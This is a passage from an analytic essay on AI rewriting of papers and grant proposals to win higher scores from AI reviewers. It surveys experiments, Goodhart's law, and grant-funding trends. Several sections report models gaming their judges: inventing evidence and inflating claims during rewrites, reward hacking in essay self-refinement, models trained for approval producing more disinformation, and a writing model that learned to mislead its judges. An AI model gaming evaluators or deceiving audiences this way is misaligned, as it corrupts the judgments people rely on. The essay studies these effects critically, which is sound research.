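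At a real conference, people still write most of the reviews. If only one of a paper's four reviewers relies on a model, and the rewrite doesn't change the other three scores, the paper's average score rises by about 0.11. Only about two of the 20 papers would then cross the threshold.

If every paper gained 0.45 points, a conference with a fixed number of places would accept the same papers as before. The harm comes from unequal gains, as in Qian and Yu's model of hiring, so it is more useful to know which papers gain most than the average gain.

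Baumann and colleagues do not give a figure for the effect on acceptance, although an earlier draft apparently did. They reprint GPT-5.1's review of that draft. The review mentions an average gain of 0.28 points and an estimate, based on ICLR 2025 data, that this would raise the chance of acceptance by 7.3 percentage points. According to the review, the draft barely explained the calculation.

### Cosmetic edits over ten rounds

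*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) criticises this experiment because its instructions did not limit the writing model to cosmetic changes and may even have encouraged deeper ones. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich ran a larger test on 984 papers, about a third of them unsuccessful, from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology. In each of ten rounds, a single open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, chose one type of edit in response and made the edit.

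The table compares the first score with the score after ten rounds. In the first row, Qwen reviewed the papers repeatedly but changed nothing.

| Edits allowed | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| **Cosmetic edits only** | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| **Instructions adapted from the 25-cent rewrite** | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| **Any edit, including invented evidence** | 28% | 36% | 36% |

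The 36% overstates the share of papers that benefited from cosmetic editing, because Qwen's scores are so unstable that 27% of papers got a higher score with no editing. In a separate check with the same review instructions, Qwen reviewed each paper three times, and for 79% of papers the three scores were not all the same. A better measure is the share of papers whose scores rose minus the share whose scores fell, which was 14 percentage points with cosmetic edits and −1 without edits. Hatzel and colleagues describe the effect as statistically clear but small.

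Cosmetic edits helped rejected papers more than accepted ones. Among rejected papers, 42% of scores rose and 19% fell, compared with 33% and 24% among accepted papers. Neither group improved without edits, so the larger gain for rejected papers isn't just low scores recovering on a second reading. Like the leniency of AI-assisted reviewers, this gain could make selection worse, but Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether the final scores were worse at separating accepted from rejected papers.

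Letting the model invent evidence worked less well than Hatzel and colleagues had expected. Scores rose about as often as with cosmetic edits but fell more often, and the overall improvement was significant only for rejected papers. The model mostly added descriptions of extra methods and experiments, and seldom made bolder inventions such as better results. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training may have discouraged the model from fabricating more, or that the reviewer may have marked papers down because the additions contradicted other parts of the text.

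### Where the two experiments disagree

The main disagreement is over the third row of the table. Hatzel and colleagues report that instructions based on those of Baumann and colleagues had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence against the original result than it sounds. Because they were running twelve tests, they set a strict threshold, requiring a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference. The probability was 0.012, which is suggestive, though the effect was tiny.

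The two experiments also differed in method. Hatzel and colleagues removed instructions that might lead to changes of substance, which may have produced some of the original gain. Their writing model made one type of edit at a time, whereas GPT-5.4 rewrote the entire paper at once. Their scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of half a point, so a gain of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10 is equivalent to 0.2 on theirs, less than half a step. They also tested only one reviewing model, which was unusually inconsistent.

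In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, a third team, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), repeated the single rewrite on a sample of other papers, and their results support a real but modest effect. Scores rose by 0.33 points when Claude Sonnet 4 both rewrote and reviewed the papers, and by 0.25 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both. Baumann and colleagues had also found smaller gains with Claude as the reviewer than with the GPT models.

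### Keeping the research fixed

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to separate presentation from scientific content. They collected more than 500 preprints (papers posted online before publication) and divided each into three parts. The writing model could freely rewrite the framing, such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, as long as it added no unsupported claims. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of the results but had to preserve the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

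The process ran for up to eight rounds. In each round the model revised the paper in response to its latest reviews, obtained three new reviews, and kept the revision only if the new reviews were sufficiently more favourable. The same model wrote both the revisions and the reviews.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87% |
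| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 4.18 | 5.42 | 80% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58% |

The average gain was 1.21 points, nearly three times the gain in the original single-rewrite experiment. Most of the difference probably comes from the repeated feedback. In the sample where a single rewrite raised scores by 0.33 and 0.25 points, the full process raised them by 1.53 and 1.02.

Choosing the best of several versions exaggerates the gain, because a version can win partly by luck. But these reviewers were much more consistent than Qwen. When they reviewed the same version three times, the scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points. With that much noise, picking the highest of eight averages would add only about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

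A more serious limitation is that authors don't know which model a reviewer will use. Yang and colleagues therefore had some of the rewritten papers reviewed by a model other than the one that had guided the rewriting. These papers gained an average of 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the guiding model reviewed them. The gain also varied widely, from 1.93 points when Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed papers rewritten for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to only 0.13 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed papers rewritten for GPT-5-mini.

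Changing how the reviewer interpreted a paper worked better than polishing its prose. Revisions that expanded the discussion or redescribed the paper's relation to earlier research were kept for the next round 45–49% of the time, compared with 28% for revisions that polished sentences. Revisions increased praise more reliably than they reduced criticism. Reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86% of rounds, but harsher about its weaknesses in 32%.

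If a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as a test on only one dataset, rewriting tended to stop raising its score at around 5.0 to 5.5. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so a weak paper could gain more than a point and still miss the threshold.

The rewriting also changed more than presentation. Three people compared the original and rewritten versions of 30 papers without knowing which was which, and by their combined ratings only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 (different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup averaged 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims averaged only 0.97. Yang and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the core science survived. I would put more weight on the low score, because a reviewer should notice when a paper claims more from the same experiments, and should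 penalise it if the evidence doesn't support the new claims.

### Whether better presentation is a better paper

One response is that the AI reviewers are right to score rewritten papers higher. Other researchers have to understand a paper before they can use it, and ICLR's review form has a separate mark for presentation. A reviewer may also have underrated a paper because its authors explained it badly. Some of the automatic rewrites made sensible additions. One added a section on societal impact to a paper about making hard-to-detect deepfakes, which Baumann and colleagues concede was not a bad idea.

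They give three replies. The first is that the rewriting involves no new experiments and caters to the AI reviewer's preferences. The second is that nobody checks the result, so authors may end up responsible for plagiarism or invented claims. The third is that the literature as a whole becomes more uniform, even if each paper becomes clearer. The second reply supports checking the text before submission, which a conscientious author would do anyway, and the third concerns harm to science, not the accuracy of the score. Only the first bears directly on whether the paper deserves the higher score, and it assumes that the AI reviewer's preferences differ from a good human reader's.

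Yang and colleagues make a more direct argument by comparing reviews from before and after rewriting. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a paper 3 out of 10 and listed its use of only two datasets as a weakness. The rewritten paper called the same two datasets complementary, and the new review repeated this as praise, though it still mentioned the narrow scope in milder terms. Three of the six original criticisms disappeared, although the rewritten paper contained no new evidence. The overall score rose to 6, and the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 out of 4.

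Clearer writing could justify the higher mark for presentation, and perhaps a higher mark for contribution if the reviewer had missed the point the first time. But the first review had correctly noted that the paper used two datasets, and the rewrite added none. Yang and colleagues chose this single paper as an illustration, so it shows how a rewrite can mislead a reviewer but not how often that happens.

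Revision can also involve real research. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a system that responds to reviews of ICLR papers by changing the code, running new experiments and updating the text. They report that it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. An AI reviewer may raise its score whether an author runs a missing experiment or merely explains its absence well, so a conference can't tell from the higher score alone which the author did.

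Conferences want papers to be both sound and readable, so some of the gain from rewriting is probably deserved. Yang and colleagues accept that no rule about the text can separate fair clarification from manipulation, because the same sentence about a paper's novelty may be accurate for one paper and inflated for another. They recommend, but did not test, having AI reviewers judge scientific soundness first, from the methods and results, and judge the writing separately.

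### The missing human comparison

Showing human reviewers the original and rewritten papers without telling them which is which could largely settle the dispute. The rewriting would look like a real improvement if the human scores rose as much as the AI scores, and like gaming if only the AI scores rose. None of the three experiments included this test. Yang and colleagues had people compare versions of the same paper, but asked them whether the content was the same, not which version was better. Hatzel and colleagues call for human reviews of both versions, and GPT-5.1's review of the draft by Baumann and colleagues listed the lack of such reviews as a weakness.

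The closest evidence comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Meta. It describes a system that searches for review criteria that predict how often other researchers will cite a paper, then rewrites papers to score better on those criteria, with instructions to change the presentation and leave the experimental results alone. People with relevant expertise compared the original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 79% of the time.

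This is the best support for the view that rewriting can improve papers, and the few human raters in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues also mildly preferred GPT-4's abstracts. But a preference doesn't show how large the improvement is. A reviewer could prefer the revised version of a weak paper and still reject both versions. Someone comparing two versions may also reward fluent prose without checking whether the new claims follow from the results. Zhao and colleagues rewrote papers to raise their predicted citations, so their result may not apply to papers that a model has rewritten to raise their AI review scores.

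As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published blind human review scores for both the original and rewritten versions of papers revised to raise AI scores. Such a test could not rely on a conference's existing reviews, because those cover only the submitted version. Researchers would have to recruit reviewers and randomly assign each one a single version of a paper. Separate scores for clarity and soundness would show whether reviewers were rewarding the prose or thought better of the research.

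The test does not need to be very large. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 175 reviews of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.45 points. With the 60 papers in the original experiment, that is about three reviews of each version of each paper. It may be harder to find reviewers who know the subject but have not seen the paper, since authors in this field often post their work online before a conference reviews it.

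## Writing models trained or revised on a judge's score

An author who rewrites a paper for eight rounds, keeping the versions that a model scores highly, is adapting one text to one judge. Developers can also train the writing model itself on the judge's scores, so that everything it writes afterwards suits that judge. Both methods use repeated feedback to raise scores, and how much of the rise reflects better writing depends on what affects the scores besides quality.

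### The part of a score gain that is real

Write a submission's score as S = Q + E, where Q is its quality and E is everything else that moves the score, such as luck or a judge's taste for long words. Suppose someone picks high-scoring submissions from a pool. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve), then on average

gain in quality = gain in score × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

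Both gains are measured from the pool's average, and var is the variance, which measures how widely Q or E differs between submissions. If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real, so a submission scoring 10 points above average is typically 5 points better than average. If E's variance is four times Q's, only a fifth of the gain is real, or 2 points.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version of this formula. The formula is fairly reassuring, because a higher score still means higher quality on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this result depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top scorers. For example, if one submission in a thousand happens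 to trigger a quirk in the judge that adds 50 points, the top ten of 10,000 submissions will probably be mostly ones of ordinary quality that triggered it.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", in the wording that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen:

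- **Regressional:** the score contains noise, as in the formula. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets better players than average, but not the best ones.
- **Extremal:** the generator moves outside the range in which the score was reliable. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and a judge that has seen only short ones may go on rewarding length beyond it.
- **Causal:** a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
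- **Adversarial:** the generator finds the judge's weaknesses and exploits them.

Active optimisation can do worse than selection because it changes the submissions. Someone choosing among finished drafts gets whatever quality comes with a high score. A generator that adapts can raise E without improving quality, or even raise E at the expense of quality. If padding an essay lowers its quality by 1 point but raises E by 2, the score still rises by 1.

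Gao and colleagues used a large model's scores in place of human opinion. They trained smaller judges to imitate the large model, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller judges. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the outputs rose at first, then fell. Generating many outputs and keeping the one the smaller judge scored highest could also cause this decline. Training reached a higher peak than this kind of selection, so selection is not always the safer method. The decline was less severe with larger judges and with judges trained on more examples.

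### Essays that improved only in the judge's opinion

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration in which people scored the writing separately from the AI judge. It used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications, taken from a 2019 collection. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. The author then revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Afterward, hired readers with humanities backgrounds scored the essays on the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody read two versions of the same essay.

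The judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. After the revisions, the judge's scores were much higher than the readers', which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. The problem was milder when GPT-4 was both author and judge. GPT-4's scores were still inflated, but the readers' scores also rose in the later rounds.

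A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the readers'. The inflation therefore didn't come simply from a model scoring model-edited prose higher. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the readers' was clear when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

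Another possible explanation is that the judge gives higher scores to authors who take its advice. If so, a judge that saw three rounds should have inflated its scores regardless of what the author saw. But with only 23 essays in each setting, the experiment could have missed a real gap, so I would treat the explanation as open.

An employer's model doesn't normally see an applicant's drafts, so it is more like the separate copy. The experiment is mainly relevant to writers. Someone who polishes an essay in one long chat should not take the chatbot's rising marks as evidence that the essay is getting better.

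### Models trained to win over an audience

Unlike Pan and colleagues, who revised only the essays, El and Zou (2025) trained the models themselves in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

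The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than its untrained version. GPT-4o identified the deceptive messages, which are those containing misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
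| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff between gains and harms look worse. For instance, it reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, it also pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another.

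Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Each percentage is based on 1,024 messages, so Qwen went from about 9 misleading sales pitches to 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest increase is in Qwen's deceptive social media posts, which rose from about 17 to 49, while Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age and income, the models again gained support. Averaged over both models and both methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18%, but disinformation in elections did not rise. Competition for approval can evidently make a model less honest, but the effect varies a good deal with the model and the audience.

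El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is almost exactly the simulated win rate, so people outside the training loop confirmed the gain in persuasiveness. But El and Zou asked only which description would make them more likely to buy, and nobody received a product. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the original description didn't mention and a buyer could check only after the case arrived.

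The share of Llama's sales pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misleading rose by only 0.3 percentage points, while the win rate rose by about 6 points. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, most of the gain must have come from other changes in the pitches, which may have been harmless or even helpful.

### Research systems that learn from AI reviewers

Some developers build these loops to improve the work. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to write machine-learning papers and another, CycleReviewer, to judge them. CycleReviewer learned from ICLR 2024 papers and their human reviews. It correctly predicted the conference's decision on 74% of papers it had not seen, about as well as a single human reviewer. The writing model then produced three papers from each set of references and was trained to write more like the one CycleReviewer scored highest and less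 like the one it scored lowest.

This training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36 out of 10. Generating 100 papers and keeping the best raised it to 7.02. CycleReviewer gave an average of 5.69 to papers that conferences had accepted, so it scored the selected papers higher than published research.

Three human experts outside the loop disagreed with the comparison to published papers. Each read ten of the selected papers without knowing who had written them, and their average score was 4.8. Human reviewers had given an average of 5.5 to all ICLR 2024 submissions and 6.4 to the accepted ones. The experts did prefer the papers to those of an earlier system, Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which averaged 3.6.

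The experts read no unselected papers, so their scores can't show how much of the gain from selection was real. Selection may have improved the papers, and CycleReviewer may have overrated the system's work from the start. Its good record on human papers evidently didn't carry over to papers selected for its high scores, as extremal Goodhart would predict. To save time, Weng and colleagues also had the model invent its experimental results, so the experts' score of 4.8 measures only how good the research looked on paper.

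*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where AI systems submit proposals and papers, receive AI reviews and revise their work. A submission needs votes from three of five models to be accepted. After review and revision, the acceptance rate for 84 proposals rose from 0% to 45.2%, and the number of papers accepted rose from one to seven out of ten.

The five judges had very different standards. DeepSeek V3 accepted nine of the ten papers before revision, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 accepted none even after revision. GPT-4o's acceptances rose from zero to six after revision, and GPT-4.1's from two to seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only two of the revised papers, so at least five of the seven successful papers must have depended on votes from DeepSeek and both OpenAI models.

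Zhang and colleagues also had two models compare the old and new versions of each paper. The models picked the new one 90–95% of the time, and 100% when it came with a letter explaining the changes. The researchers see this as evidence that dialogue between authors and reviewers is valuable. But a letter doesn't make the paper better, and it shows the judge which version is the revision. There were only ten papers, so the increase amounts to very few judgments.

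Only AI judges measured these gains. Zhang and colleagues tested their comparison method on real ICLR papers, excluding borderline ones, and the best model picked the accepted paper over the rejected one about 82% of the time. But as with CycleReviewer, a judge that is accurate on ordinary papers may not be accurate on papers revised in response to AI reviews.

Developers have kept building such systems. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform where AI systems can submit papers, read the reviews and post new versions without human help. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses an AI reviewer during the research process, but switches it off while the system explores a dataset so that criticism doesn't restrict the search too early.

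### Why a second AI judge may not be enough

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how a panel of several models can fail as an independent check. They trained small judges to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained writing models on the small judges' scores. The larger model then scored the writing models' output.

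When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the writing models eventually earned nearly perfect scores from them but falling scores from the larger judge. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose together. The researchers read the output and found that one writing model had learned to mislead its judges instead of doing what users asked, even though higher scores from the larger judge would normally count as confirmation that the writing had improved. The same tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, and put Llama 3.1 8B ahead of Gemini 2.5 on a public creative writing test. Warning the larger judge about the tactic did not stop it from being fooled.

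The two other writing models did not do as well on the public test, so training does not always produce this result. But it shows that high marks from an outside model can't replace reading the work. Having the judge reason before it scores is not a reliable safeguard either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that training with judges that answered directly usually produced better writing models than training with judges that reasoned first, at least according to a separate reference evaluator.

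### Experiments in which the evaluator changes too

In all these experiments, the judge stayed the same while the generator or its text adapted. Real evaluators adapt too, as employers on Freelancer.com did when they began to discount tailored proposals. A direct test of an arms race would have to let both the generator and the judge adapt.

Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, how much replacing the judge might help. Under simplifying assumptions, using k fresh judges in turn instead of one improves the final quality in proportion to the logarithm of k, so going from one judge to two helps as much as going from two to four. Replacing the judge does not reduce regressional error, because a new judge can be as noisy as the old one.

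Several experiments come close to testing both the writer and the judge. *EvoLM* (2026) alternately trains a writing model and a model that sets the marking criteria, but the judge that applies those criteria stays fixed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has one model look for weaknesses in a fixed judge while an auditor learns to detect the exploitation. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a single model writes moral arguments and judges them, so training changes both roles at once, but nothing in that design pushes the judge to resist the writer.

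Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let writers and reviewers of scientific papers adapt to each other. The title refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. The language model underneath, GPT-5.5, stays the same, and the system edits the code and instructions around it:

1. For a fixed period, one reviewer accepts or rejects the writers' papers. The system keeps changes to the writers that get more papers accepted.
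2. Meanwhile, it develops rival reviewers and tests how well they reproduce people's decisions on real papers.
3. At the end of the period, the best reviewer takes over, and the writers' old acceptance records no longer count.
4. The AI papers that the old reviewer had accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn extra credit for rejecting them.

Iacob and colleagues compared the best resulting writer with one developed against a fixed reviewer. Four AI reviewers judged both writers' papers.

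| Share of papers accepted by | Writer developed against a fixed reviewer | Writer developed against changing reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sakana AI's reviewer** | 1% | 5% |
| **A reviewer from an earlier system, HyperAgents** | 12% | 40% |
| **A reviewer selected only for matching human decisions** | 64% | 86% |
| **The reviewer that learned to reject AI papers** | 10% | 31% |
| **Average** | 21.8% | 40.5% |

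Finding the writer in the last column took about five times as much computing, but another writer from the same search reached 38.8% with roughly equal computing. The gain also doesn't depend on the fourth reviewer, which came from the same search. Without that reviewer, the averages are 26% and 44%. But the fixed reviewer in the comparison appears to have been Sakana's, which rejected almost everything. A writer can learn little from such a reviewer, so some of the gain may come from a more informative reviewer and not from the contest between the two sides.

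The writer paired with a fixed reviewer got 64% of its papers past the lenient reviewer but only 10% past the stricter one. The writer that had adapted got 31% past the stricter one. Whether its papers were also better is unknown, because Iacob and colleagues showed none of them to human reviewers.

The stricter reviewer also harmed human authors. It accepted about 30% of both human and AI papers, so it did not share the lenient reviewer's preference for AI papers, but people had accepted half of the human papers in the test. With an acceptance rate of 32% and an accuracy of 80%, the reviewer must have rejected about 19 of every 50 papers that people had accepted, and accepted about 1 of every 50 that they had rejected. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

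The evidence for the same method is firmer in programming, where tests can show whether code works. The best program-writing system developed with a changing code reviewer solved 82.1% of new tasks, against 75.0% for one developed without it. On Olympiad mathematics proofs, marked by AI graders, the method's best system averaged 4.33 out of 7, while an existing hand-built system averaged 4.07. That lead disappeared when the grader from the same search was excluded (4.03 against 4.08).

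One team controlled both sides of this contest and wanted both to improve. It could test each new reviewer against thousands of human decisions or other known answers. But employers and applicants have conflicting interests, and an employer who retrains a screening model seldom knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the evaluator is not enough if the evaluator and the model it scores merely settle into gaming that is harder to detect.

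## Research grants after AI lowered the cost of applying

A grant proposal describes research that nobody has done yet, so funders depend even more than conference reviewers do on how well an applicant presents an idea. Many funders' rules let applicants get some help from language models but forbid reviewers to use them to judge proposals.

### More applications for the money available

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected application numbers from 12 funders and published them in *Nature* in 2026. Applications in 2025 were 57% higher on average than in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The increases ranged from 14%, for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy, to 142%, for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships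 for early-career researchers.

Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part, but they write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether or how AI use is linked to the changes, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026).

The timing suggests that AI may not be the only cause. Applications had risen by only 17% by 2024, which implies a jump of about 34% in 2025 alone, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Applicants may have needed time to get used to the tools, and the tools also improved. But Marie Curie applications rose from 10,360 in 2024 to about 17,000 in 2025, and the European Commission attributes the increase to researchers based outside the EU, as Science|Business reported in *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Policy changes at American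 agencies had made US funding harder to get, which may have led some researchers to look abroad. AI could also have made it easier for people outside Europe to apply, so the two explanations are compatible.

Tighter budgets can also increase applications, because they lower success rates and rejected researchers often apply again. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, supports half as many projects as it did seven years earlier, while applications have risen by more than 80%, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That trend began well before ChatGPT. The Marie Curie success rate fell from 16.4% in 2024 to 9.6% in 2025, which raises the average number of attempts needed to succeed from about six to about ten.

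The most direct evidence that AI increases the number of applications comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH reported in 2025 that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. But it also said that relatively few investigators averaged more than six a year, so these extreme cases can't explain a general rise.

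### When nearly every proposal scores well

Scores have risen along with the number of proposals. Marie Curie reviewers mark proposals out of 100, and a proposal needs at least 70 to qualify. Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that about 5% of proposals now fall below that threshold, down from about 20%. The political scientist Kevin Munger, discussing their data in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, points out that the distribution of scores was stable from 2018 to 2024 and changed abruptly in 2025. Some proposals that scored 97 did not get funding that year.

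This is score compression, and it makes selection more like a lottery. Suppose reviewers' scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a strong proposal would get 95 on average and a weaker one 85. The weaker one then comes out ahead only about 1% of the time. If both applicants use AI and this raises the averages to 96 and 94, the weaker proposal comes out ahead 32% of the time, although the research it describes is no better. If the averages were equal, each proposal would come out ahead half the time.

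The example assumes that reviewers' errors stay the same size. If the errors shrank to 0.6 points, the weaker proposal would again win only 1% of the time. High scores therefore don't prove that selection has become worse. A better test would be to have a second panel score the same proposals and see how often it chose the same winners.

The reason for the higher scores is also unclear. The larger number of applications doesn't explain them, because an influx of unsuitable applicants should have increased the share below the threshold. AI may have made the proposals clearer or improved the plans themselves. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, perhaps because some of them secretly used AI. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores than others. Bulla and Mikula argue that, with AI-assisted writing, how well a proposal is written no longer shows how good its science is. If they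 are right, reviewers can no longer see real differences between projects, and choosing almost at random wastes good ideas. Random choice does less harm if the plans themselves have improved.

Grant review was unreliable before anyone used ChatGPT. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, cite correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers of the same proposal at major funders. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers would correlate at only about 0.49. Luck therefore decided many cases near the cut-off.

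### AI use and success at two American agencies

Researchers can rarely study how AI affects funding decisions because funders keep unsuccessful proposals confidential. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained them from two large American universities. Their data cover about 5,700 proposals from 2021 to 2025, 4,100 to the NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. They also analysed 131,000 publicly listed awards from the two agencies.

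They estimated AI use from the words in each abstract, using Liang and colleagues' method. They measured how often words appeared in abstracts from 2021, before language models were in wide use, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the same abstracts and measured again. In an invented example, "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new collection, AI has probably altered about a fifth of them, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The real method combines the evidence from many words. Abstracts are short, so the estimate for any one proposal is rough, and it doesn't measure AI help with the rest of the proposal or with the idea.

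AI use rose sharply from 2023. The proposals split into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which models seemed to have altered around 10–15% of the sentences.

Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same researcher, so lasting differences in talent or reputation between researchers can't explain the results. At the NIH, proposals with high AI use (the 75th percentile) were about four percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low AI use (the 25th percentile). At the NSF there was no significant link. The NSF sample was less than half the size of the NIH sample, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

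As far as Qian knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers, so AI evaluators' preference for AI prose is an unlikely explanation. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may reward incremental projects that will reliably produce several papers, and that AI helps applicants fit this pattern. The later results are consistent with this, as NIH projects with high AI use led to about 5% more publications in their first year or two but no significant increase in highly cited papers.

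The proposals with more AI use were also less distinctive. Qian and colleagues used the same kind of similarity measure that Baumann and colleagues used on reviews. They compared each abstract with everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts by distinctiveness. Awards with high AI use ranked lower than those with low AI use, by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. Submitted proposals showed the same tendency.

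AI making prose sound alike doesn't seem to be the reason. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite the abstracts from 2021, their average distinctiveness hardly changed. The ideas themselves must differ, but it is uncertain whether AI changed them. Researchers may use AI more for routine proposals and write their unusual ones by hand. This could also explain the NIH result, if routine proposals are more likely to be funded. Qian and colleagues say they found only correlations.

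### A private gain and a collective loss

If AI pushes proposals towards familiar ideas, each applicant can benefit while science as a whole loses. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment for the same disease. One familiar approach has a 20% chance of working, and ten unusual ones each have a 10% chance. A careful reviewer who looks at one proposal at a time will prefer the familiar approach, so each laboratory has good reason to propose it.

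If all ten laboratories take the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of a treatment is 20%. If each tries a different unusual approach with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The funder gets a worse result by choosing the better proposal every time, because it judges each proposal separately when its value depends on what the other laboratories are doing.

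Qian and colleagues measured a far smaller shift than the one in this example. Some convergence may be useful, since several teams working on a promising idea can check one another's results. But a funder that wants variety can't rely on individual reviewers to provide it. Someone has to look at the whole set of grants, and applicants' use of AI may make this more important.

### How much judging funders leave to AI

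UKRI lets reviewers use generative AI only to improve the language of their reviews. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* forbids them to enter any part of an application into an AI tool or to speculate about whether the applicant used AI. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across Europe, adopted similar rules in March 2026. The ERC's guidelines forbid reviewers to use AI to summarise proposals, assess them or draft reviews.

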